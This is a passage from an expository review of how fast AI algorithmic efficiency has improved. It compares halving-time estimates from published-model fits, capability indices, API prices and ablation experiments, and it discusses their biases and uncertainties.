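Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that better software libraries for running networks on chips are a second reason. Someone who retrains AlexNet today also uses those libraries, which would hide part of the progress. But the libraries mainly make the same operations run faster, which wouldn't change the operation counts that both studies largely relied on. The simplest explanation may be noise, since 16 months is well within the 4-to-25-month range.

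### Eight months for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the same approach for language models. They gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, and 231 of the models had all the information the fit required. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Each had a loss on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with two versions, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Most of the losses came from the papers, but they also tested 25 models themselves. To stop a few large papers from dominating, they again kept at most three models from each paper.

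They started from a scaling law that treats the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately, and let the effect of both grow with time:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−α_year·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_year·t)

They set E to zero in their preferred version because the data were too noisy to estimate this floor reliably. A and B vary by benchmark, and all other parameters are shared.

The effective number of parameters grows at a rate of α_year/α per year and the effective amount of data at β_year/β. Since compute is about 6·N·D, the two rates add up:

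T = ln 2 / (α_year/α + β_year/β)

The coefficients in the conference version of the paper give a sum of −0.001/0.083 + 0.038/0.030 ≈ 1.25, which corresponds to a halving time of 6.6 months. The median over the bootstrap refits was 6.1 months.

Almost all of that comes from the data term. Taken literally, this result means that newer methods needed less text but no fewer parameters. But the split isn't reliable, because across the refits a higher value for one yearly coefficient tended to come with a lower value for the other. The fit also can't separate better algorithms from better text, so part of the measured gain may be due to cleaner training data.

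To estimate the headline figure of eight months, Ho and colleagues tried 15 formulas, each with six settings for how strongly the fit penalised large coefficients. They scored every version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Pooling results across formulas gave a median of 7.5 months.

Their robustness checks gave medians of 5.4 months with a floor under the loss, 5.5 with an allowance for vocabulary size, and 4.5 with an allowance for similarity between models from the same paper. Changing the definition of D had a larger effect. In the main analysis, D is the size of the training set, however many times the model went through it, even though some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. Counting every token the model processed shortened the median to 3.0 months. When the researchers also assumed a single pass for models with no reported number, the median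 fell to 1.7 months and the interval included negative values, which would mean that efficiency had got worse. An allowance for the diminishing value of repeated text brought the median back up to 5.8 months.

### Why the interval widened

The March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The conference version later that year gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one, but this one was wider, mostly because the conference version reported a different interval and not because the evidence had weakened.

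| Version | Preferred formula | Pooled formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
| Conference version, 95% interval | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Conference version, 90% interval | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint's summary gave the interval for the preferred formula, which covers only the uncertainty within that formula. The conference version's summary gave the pooled interval, which also covers uncertainty about which formula is right. The preprint already included a wide pooled interval.

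The estimates themselves also changed, because Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled results. The preprint had combined the ten versions with the best predictions, which could include the same formula several times with different penalties. The conference paper included each formula only once, with its best penalty, so the pooled set was more varied.

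The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it is almost too wide to use. A halving time of 22.5 months means a 1.4-fold gain per year, and one of 1.7 months means a gain of more than 130-fold. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fast end, and gains of that size would have been hard to miss.

They also checked more directly by looking for later models that matched a well-known model's loss with less compute. In the preprint, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM (2019) halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher (2021). The conference version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for another model, ALiBi. Each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models. Still, the halving time for language models also depends on the target, varying by a factor of about 2.5 in the preprint.

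### The 22,000-fold total

People often quote this work's estimate of total progress instead of its rate of progress. According to both versions of the paper, better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

No one measured that number. It comes from extending the fitted rate over nine years, and it is very sensitive to rounding. Nine years contain 13.5 halvings of eight months, which makes 2^13.5, or about 11,600. The larger figure requires the unrounded 7.5 months, since 2^14.4 is about 21,600. Other estimates from the same two versions give very different totals:

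| Halving time | Implied gain over nine years |
|---|---|
| 22.5 months (slow end of the pooled interval) | 28× |
| 8.4 months (preprint, preferred formula) | 7,400× |
| 8 months (rounded headline) | 11,600× |
| 7.5 months (conference version, pooled) | 21,600× |
| 6.1 months (conference version, preferred formula) | 210,000× |

The starting date also sometimes varies. Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to account for the total gain by experiment, date it from 2012. A 22,000-fold gain over those 11 years would mean a halving time of about nine months.

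Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their collection shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. They don't find this surprising, because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model large enough for such a comparison. They add that some improvements may stop helping as models grow while others help only large models, so the product of nine years of gains may not describe any model that someone could build.

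### Scaling and the Transformer

Over the same nine years, the compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms account for the rest. In a Shapley analysis of pairs of language models, larger models and more data also account for most of the improvement (60% to 95%), and algorithms account for 5% to 40%.

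For example, between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and GPT-3, 50% of the gain came from more parameters, 26% from more data and 24% from better use of data. Between an early Transformer in 2018 and GPT-2 a year later, algorithms contributed only 5%. These shares aren't directly comparable with the image results, because "scaling" here includes data. Combining compute and data in the same way for the image results, scaling accounts for about 55% of the gain.

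To estimate the contribution of the Transformer, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was 5.4%. They calculated that an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The preprint's estimate was 7.2. At eight months per halving, the gain from this one design equals about two years of average progress.

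The factor is smaller than the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found for translation, and it probably depends on the test. Transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do, and the fit did not adjust for each model's context length.

The estimate for another innovation, the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, changed a lot between versions. The law showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. The preprint put the saving from correcting this at 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and fourfold for one the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Epoch AI translated this into 8 to 16 months of progress. The conference version gives 1.25-fold and 1.6-fold, equivalent to three to five months. The saving grows with scale in both versions, so this is a small but fairly clear case of a scale-dependent innovation.

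### Compute budgets are not random

Researchers running an experiment decide how much compute each method gets, but for published models the developers made that decision, and the quality of their methods may have influenced it. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) works out how this could affect the results of Ho and colleagues.

Their formula uses the same efficiency for every developer in a given year, although some laboratories have better methods than others. If those laboratories also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to the data, which makes the exponent β too high and the rate of progress, β_year/β, too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less, the bias is in the opposite direction. Whitfill considers both cases plausible.

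Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from the language study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the quality of methods and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that the language study overstated the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, while the preprint's fit put it at 0.04. If the experimental value is right and β_year is unchanged, the overstatement is about ninefold, and a halving time of eight months becomes six years. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, and it is probably far too large. The experiments fitted a formula with a floor under the loss, but Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has none. Leaving out a floor makes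 every effect, including that of time, look smaller as a percentage of the loss. β and β_year would then both be too low, and much of the error would cancel in their ratio.

Ho and colleagues also suggest that the exponent is low because most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike. When they added a floor, the exponents barely changed, but the fit put the floor at about zero, which can't be right for natural text. The size of the selection bias is still unknown. Whitfill suggests addressing the bias with experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random.

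### Constant by assumption

Both formulas assume a constant rate, so fitting them would produce a single rate even if all the progress had come in two bursts.

The preferred language formula explains about 91% of the variation in loss among models not used to fit it, but much of that variation comes from differences in size and between benchmarks, so the close fit isn't strong support for a steady trend. A formula that assumes no progress has a mean squared error of 0.063 on those models, and the preferred formula reduces it by about a quarter, to 0.047. This reduction is decent evidence that efficiency improved, but it gives little information about when the improvement happened.

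The formula's remaining error is also about as large as the effect of two years of algorithmic progress. A mean squared error of 0.047 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the loss. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by around 10%, which lowers the loss by about 0.1. Averaging over many models helps, but the collection has few from before 2017.

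Changes in how people test models can make the timing even less certain. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, the equivalent of nearly four years of progress. They expect such effects to be rare in their collection. They also estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context, meaning more preceding text for each prediction, may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

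Erdil and Besiroglu didn't test whether the rate of efficiency improvement changed over time for image models. They wanted to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year, but they had too few networks, most of them from the later years. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

Ho and colleagues tested in several ways whether progress had sped up. The most direct test splits the models at a cutoff year and estimates one halving time for those before it and another for those after. They tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was faster after the cutoff in all five cases, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. The five results aren't independent, since each split uses mostly the same models. A real and lasting change in 2017 should also have produced a clear difference at the neighbouring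 cutoffs, but the differences there were slight. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and add that their method lacks the statistical power to detect a smaller one.

Another fit was meant to measure progress without the Transformer, using only the models with older designs, about half the collection. The 90% interval ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, so the fit couldn't establish that those designs had improved at all.

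The remaining tests let the scaling exponents change, which would make efficiency gains depend on scale. The table compares the lowest prediction errors for these formulas, along with one that gives each benchmark its own rate of progress:

| Formula | Error, preprint | Error, conference version |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Constant rate (preferred) | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.063 | 0.051 |
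| Constant rate and changing exponents | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Constant rate, separate exponents for Transformers | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Constant rate for each benchmark | 0.048 | 0.042 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that changing exponents contributed very little. A formula that allowed progress only through exponents predicted about as badly as one that allowed no progress, and in the combined formula nearly all the improvement came from the constant rate. In both versions of the paper, they also report that their preferred formula did better than all three alternatives with varying exponents.

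That was only narrowly true of the preprint. After the corrections to the data, two of the three alternatives did slightly better than the preferred formula. One of them uses separate exponents for Transformers, and if those exponents really differ, the Transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. The differences between the formulas' results are too small to prove this, but they no longer support a single gain that applies at every scale.

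The test may also have been too weak to detect much change in the exponents. As printed, the formula ties each exponent to the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. An exponent could change noticeably only if its coefficient were large, and five of the six settings penalised large coefficients. In the conference version, the formula in which only the exponents changed had an error of about 0.063 or 0.064 with a penalty and 0.051 without one.

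The formula with the lowest error gives each benchmark its own rate. Ho and colleagues kept the single-rate formula because it predicted nearly as well with fewer coefficients and was easier to interpret. That is reasonable for a summary, but the eight-month figure therefore assumes one rate across benchmarks as well as across years.

The language data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses capability scores for models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It estimates efficiency gains of 16- to 60-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate roughly threefold.

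## Estimates from general capability scores and prices

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether it can fix a software bug or solve a physics problem. Loss also doesn't reflect most of the effect of post-training. Outsiders can't measure loss for Claude or Gemini, because the developers don't release the versions from before post-training. Researchers who want to include recent models have therefore turned to benchmark scores. Their estimates of the efficiency gain range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

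*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. The best models then all score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them. Hard tests can also fail to separate weak models. For example, GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

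### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues (Ho also led the 2024 language study) get around this by combining 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict every score as

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function again. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models.

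No benchmark has to cover every model. If models A and B were scored on an easy test, and B and C on a hard one, B's two scores link the tests, so A can be compared with C. To keep these links reliable, the researchers left out any model with fewer than four scores. They fixed the scale by assigning a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, an easy test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to.

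On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% respectively, which look fairly close. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5, the same two models would score 1% and 68%.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time. The best models still gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. One number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

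### Converting capability into compute

An efficiency gain is a factor of compute, so the next step is to work out how much compute a unit of capability is worth. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they looked within families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in size, since differences in capability there should come from compute alone. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

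With k known, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting a year's improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9 times as much compute, so the main estimate is a sixfold efficiency gain per year, or a halving time of 4.6 months.

That figure depends on 12 models, and the three families disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
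|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

If compute does less for capability, software must have done more, and because k sits in an exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also tried other methods:

| Method | Gain per year |
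|---|---|
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× |
| k from all models, models with the best software | 3.5× |
| k from the three families, most capable models (main estimate) | 6× |
| k from the three families, models with the best software | 9× |
| Compute of successive models at similar capability | 10× (median; range 2× to 400×) |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× |

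The two lowest figures are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so estimating k from all models attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. The regression in the last row is meant to separate these effects, but like the fits to published losses, it can't do so reliably when compute grew as methods improved.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the same kind of conversion from a different measure of capability, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Within the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthened it by 37%.

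The rest of the estimate follows roughly from the overall trend. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.454, effective compute must grow 14-fold a year to produce that increase. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 for software. The published estimate, from a more careful version of this calculation, is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. Whitfill and colleagues warn that two families provide little evidence for the exponent. They also saw signs that extra compute helps less at the largest sizes. If so, software explains more of the recent growth in time horizons, and compute less.

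### Lines on a graph

The highest estimates come from a simpler method that needs no k. In an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher picks a score, then finds the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models gives the efficiency gain. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

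Scher checked the method on two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher added 10% for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later and did better on the benchmarks with 7.8 × 10^23 operations, 11 times fewer. At that rate, the required compute halves every 2.2 months, a 47-fold efficiency gain per year.

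The calculation uses only two data points. If Alibaba had released the second model three months later, the same elevenfold saving would have worked out to a 16-fold gain per year.

Most of the lines in the full analysis have more points than that, but not many:

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
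| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The line for a score of 10 is the least robust. It is based on three models, and when Scher left one out, the estimated gain changed from 70-fold a year to 1.2-fold or ten million-fold, depending on the model.

The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week, so the line overstates progress. Removing Grok 3 does not fix the problem, because the line still shows a gain of over 3,000-fold a year.

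The lines for the lowest scores have a different flaw. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, counts as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 because weaker models from before 2023 lacked either a score or a compute estimate. A much smaller model could surely have reached 5 by then, so these lines start too high and fall too steeply.

The 60-fold figure in the analysis's title is a weighted average of the slopes, with weights that Scher chose by judgement. The three lines with only two models each got no weight. Removing the line for 45, which did get weight, lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median of all twelve lines is 16-fold, which is a better summary of numbers this scattered. When a reader objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both known for heavy use of compute, Scher removed them and got an average of 44-fold and the same median. Scher's own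 overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's lines show how fast later developers catch up with something a model can already do, not how fast better software improves the best models. The second rate is harder to observe because it depends on how well the old methods would have worked with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried that.

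Catching up is likely to be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, they can copy published methods, and they know that the goal is possible. This isn't certain, though. If extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, a better method there could improve results as much as a very large increase in compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the distinction. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to scale and finds that better methods matter most for smaller, cheaper models. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

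How quickly developers can catch up using less compute matters a great deal for rules that ban training above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and notes that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as efficiency improved. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted compute today. Developers could train it within the limit in a little over four years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or in less than 14 months if it improved 60-fold a year.

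The sixfold estimate and the 3.5-fold estimate from time horizons are closer to measuring progress at the frontier, because both follow the most capable models rather than the cheapest ones. This explains part of the gap between them and MIRI's figures, though the intervals are so wide that the true gap may be small.

### Prices as a check

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, but they publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens by the cheapest provider's price per token, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. Their main results use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

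Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to software, and the researchers tried to remove the effects of two of them. The first is competition, which can force a company to accept a smaller profit. To address this, they estimated a separate trend for open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The second is cheaper hardware. The researchers assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so they divided the annual price-reduction factor by 1.43.

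| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 90% interval for the adjusted figure | 1.5× to 6.8× | 1.4× to 7.9× |

The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source whose title gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, or a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5 and 3.6 instead, a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

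The choice of models matters more. With every open-weight model included, the adjusted figure for the science test drops to 0.85, so software made a given score slightly more expensive, and the figure for mathematics drops to 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure describes only the best offers on the market. The rate also depends on the target score. Before these adjustments, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

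Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure the efficiency of running a model, which can change separately from training efficiency. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6·N·D operations, while running it takes about 2·N operations for each token it reads or writes. If a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the training text, training compute stays the same, but processing each token takes half as much compute.

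Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which makes them more expensive to run. The newer of Scher's two Qwen models, a reasoning model, wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher puts the cost at about $38, compared with $3.40. The newer model therefore cost 11 times as much to run on the tests, although it used one-eleventh of the training compute. Some of the reduction in training compute is still a real efficiency gain, because the two models were very close in ability before post-training.

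*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold price figure with the 2024 language study's estimate and with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The halving times are 7.5, 8 and 6 months respectively. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the price figure covers running models in 2024 and 2025, while the language study covers pretraining them between 2012 and 2023.

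For some purposes the cost of running models matters more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on how much compute each system needs to run. The rate of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty in the paper's model, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

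### Differences between companies

Whitfill's objection to the 2024 language study is that companies with better methods may also choose different amounts of compute. The same objection applies to nearly every estimate from published models.

Magic, a small AI company, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that it had matched the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. By the company's own measurements, the factor was 48 on private computer code, 45 on recent research papers and 127 on worked mathematics problems. A factor of 48 equals 20 months of progress at a tenfold gain per year, or three and a half years at a threefold gain. A trend line drawn between the two companies' models would therefore mostly show the difference between the companies.

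Magic's progress was also very uneven. Its efficiency improved 1.9-fold between late 2024 and early 2026, then 11-fold by July and another 24-fold by September.

Estimating k within families, as Ho and colleagues did, partly addresses the objection. Every model in a family has the same software, so differences in software quality can't distort the estimated effect of compute. They can still distort the trend in b, which comes from comparing the leading models of different companies. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed companies' compute budgets without affecting their methods, but nobody seems to have found a good example.

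### Compute that the estimates miss

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This is a 33-fold efficiency gain if only DistilBERT's training is counted, but there is no gain if BERT's training is included, because the total is then 103% of the original compute.

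Scher argues that the larger model's compute doesn't need counting again when the question is how much compute it takes to catch up, because that model already exists and anyone with access can use it. It does need counting when measuring progress at the frontier, because distillation can't produce the first model at a new level of capability. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, and their estimate fell only from sixfold to fivefold when they put them back. This is only mildly reassuring, since companies often don't disclose distillation and some models in the "undistilled" set may also have been distilled.

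The compute used in post-training is mostly unpublished too. Benchmark scores reflect the benefits of post-training, but most compute estimates don't count the compute it used, so efficiency gains look too large if companies have been doing more of it. Scher believes that for the vast majority of the models in the analysis, post-training compute was under 10% of pretraining compute, too little to matter, with Grok 4 as a clear exception. The benefits can be large. Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, but there isn't enough public data to turn such cases into a yearly rate.

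### Training for the test

Developers can also raise benchmark scores without making a model more useful in general. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that major AI companies had used in their announcements with ten that they hadn't. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, about as much as the best models gain in two and a half months. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the gap could be due to chance.

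An effect of that size could still change the estimated yearly rate. If all 0.12 units had appeared within one year, the true gain that year would have been about threefold instead of sixfold. Spread over three years, the same effect would lower the estimate only to about 4.6-fold. The test can't detect targeting that affects both groups of benchmarks equally, such as heavy training on short questions with clear answers.

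### A best guess

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed these estimates in 2026 and guessed that efficiency grows tenfold per year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This is equivalent to a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range of about two months to a year. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess could change from one day to the next.

One reason to treat the tenfold annual estimate with caution is that it would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in model design alone explain a gain that large and suspects that better data accounts for much of it. A more direct comparison implies a smaller gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

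The tenfold rate is much faster than the roughly threefold rate in the 2024 language study. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but the two figures can't establish that because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues also wanted to test whether the gain depends on scale by comparing progress at small and large compute budgets, but the newer data included too few leading models of different sizes.

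## Experiments that separate the sources of the gains

An experiment can change design, data or budget while holding the other two fixed, unlike a trend line through published models. Gundlach and colleagues used such experiments to account for the 2024 language study's 22,000-fold gain. They concluded that two ideas produced most of it, and that the benefit of both kept growing because training budgets did. They halved their central estimate when they revised the paper in November 2026, but did not change this conclusion.

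### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation, researchers swap one component of a working model for an older equivalent, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They retuned the learning rate after each swap so that a poor setting would not make the older component look worse. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. That is a very easy target, about as good as guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

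| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

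These savings overlap. When the researchers undid everything in the table except the optimizer, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times expected from the individual figures. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because the surrounding parts don't match.

The researchers then compared the up-to-date Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that led language modelling before 2017. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the gains from the individual changes gives 21.7. The 7.9 figure comes from lines fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual training curves instead gives 5.9.

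Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature. The estimates were 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only part of the network), 1.6-fold for better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and 3-fold for better training data. These multiply to just under 10. Multiplying by the earlier 7.9 gives about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold total.

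Even the 76 may be too high. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the tokenizer figure comes from applying an English-only tokenizer to text in many languages, and he cites a comparison in which a recent tokenizer compressed text 0 to 15% better than GPT-2's.

### An advantage that grows with compute

To find out whether the small size of the tests explained the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 11 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They used the same web text and the same amount of tuning for both.

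A Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 operations, and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss. To reach a loss of 4.4, the Transformer needs about 3 × 10^16 operations, and the LSTM needs 29 times as much compute. (In the first version of the paper, these ratios were 6.3 and 26.) The gap widens because the Transformer's scaling exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067.

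The fitted loss has a floor of 1.9, so going from 5.3 to 4.4 shrinks the distance to the floor from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. For that reduction, the Transformer needs 1.36^(1/0.093) ≈ 27 times more compute, and the LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.067) ≈ 98 times more. The compute gap between them therefore grows by a factor of 98/27 ≈ 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28, close to the reported 29.

When the exponents differ, the gain grows as a power of compute. That power is 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28 in terms of the LSTM's compute and 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39 in terms of the Transformer's. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

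Among the changes tested at several sizes, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer clearly altered the slope of the scaling line. The lines for the up-to-date Transformer and for the version with its older components restored were almost parallel, and the choice between the two optimizers made a roughly constant difference across sizes.

At the training budgets of 2017, the fitted lines imply a 77-fold advantage for the Transformer. This is well above the 9.6-fold gain that the 2024 language study estimated from published models, but fairly close to Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain for translation. If the gain depends on scale, no single figure for the Transformer is correct at every scale, and we should expect some of the disagreement between these studies.

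### Chinchilla and the reconstructed total

The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* advised developers in 2020 to put most extra compute into larger models, but the Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the 2020 error to small test models, parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period that was too long for short runs.

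Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is right, worked out the loss a developer would get by following the 2020 advice, and then calculated how much less compute the better split would need to reach the same loss. The two recipes converge over the range that the 2020 experiments covered and diverge again at larger budgets. This helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, they are about equal at 10^20 operations and differ by a factor of ten or more at the largest scales. This gain also depends on compute, but it isn't a simple power of it.

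Multiplying the pieces at 2023 budgets gives the reconstructed total:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 725× | 352× |
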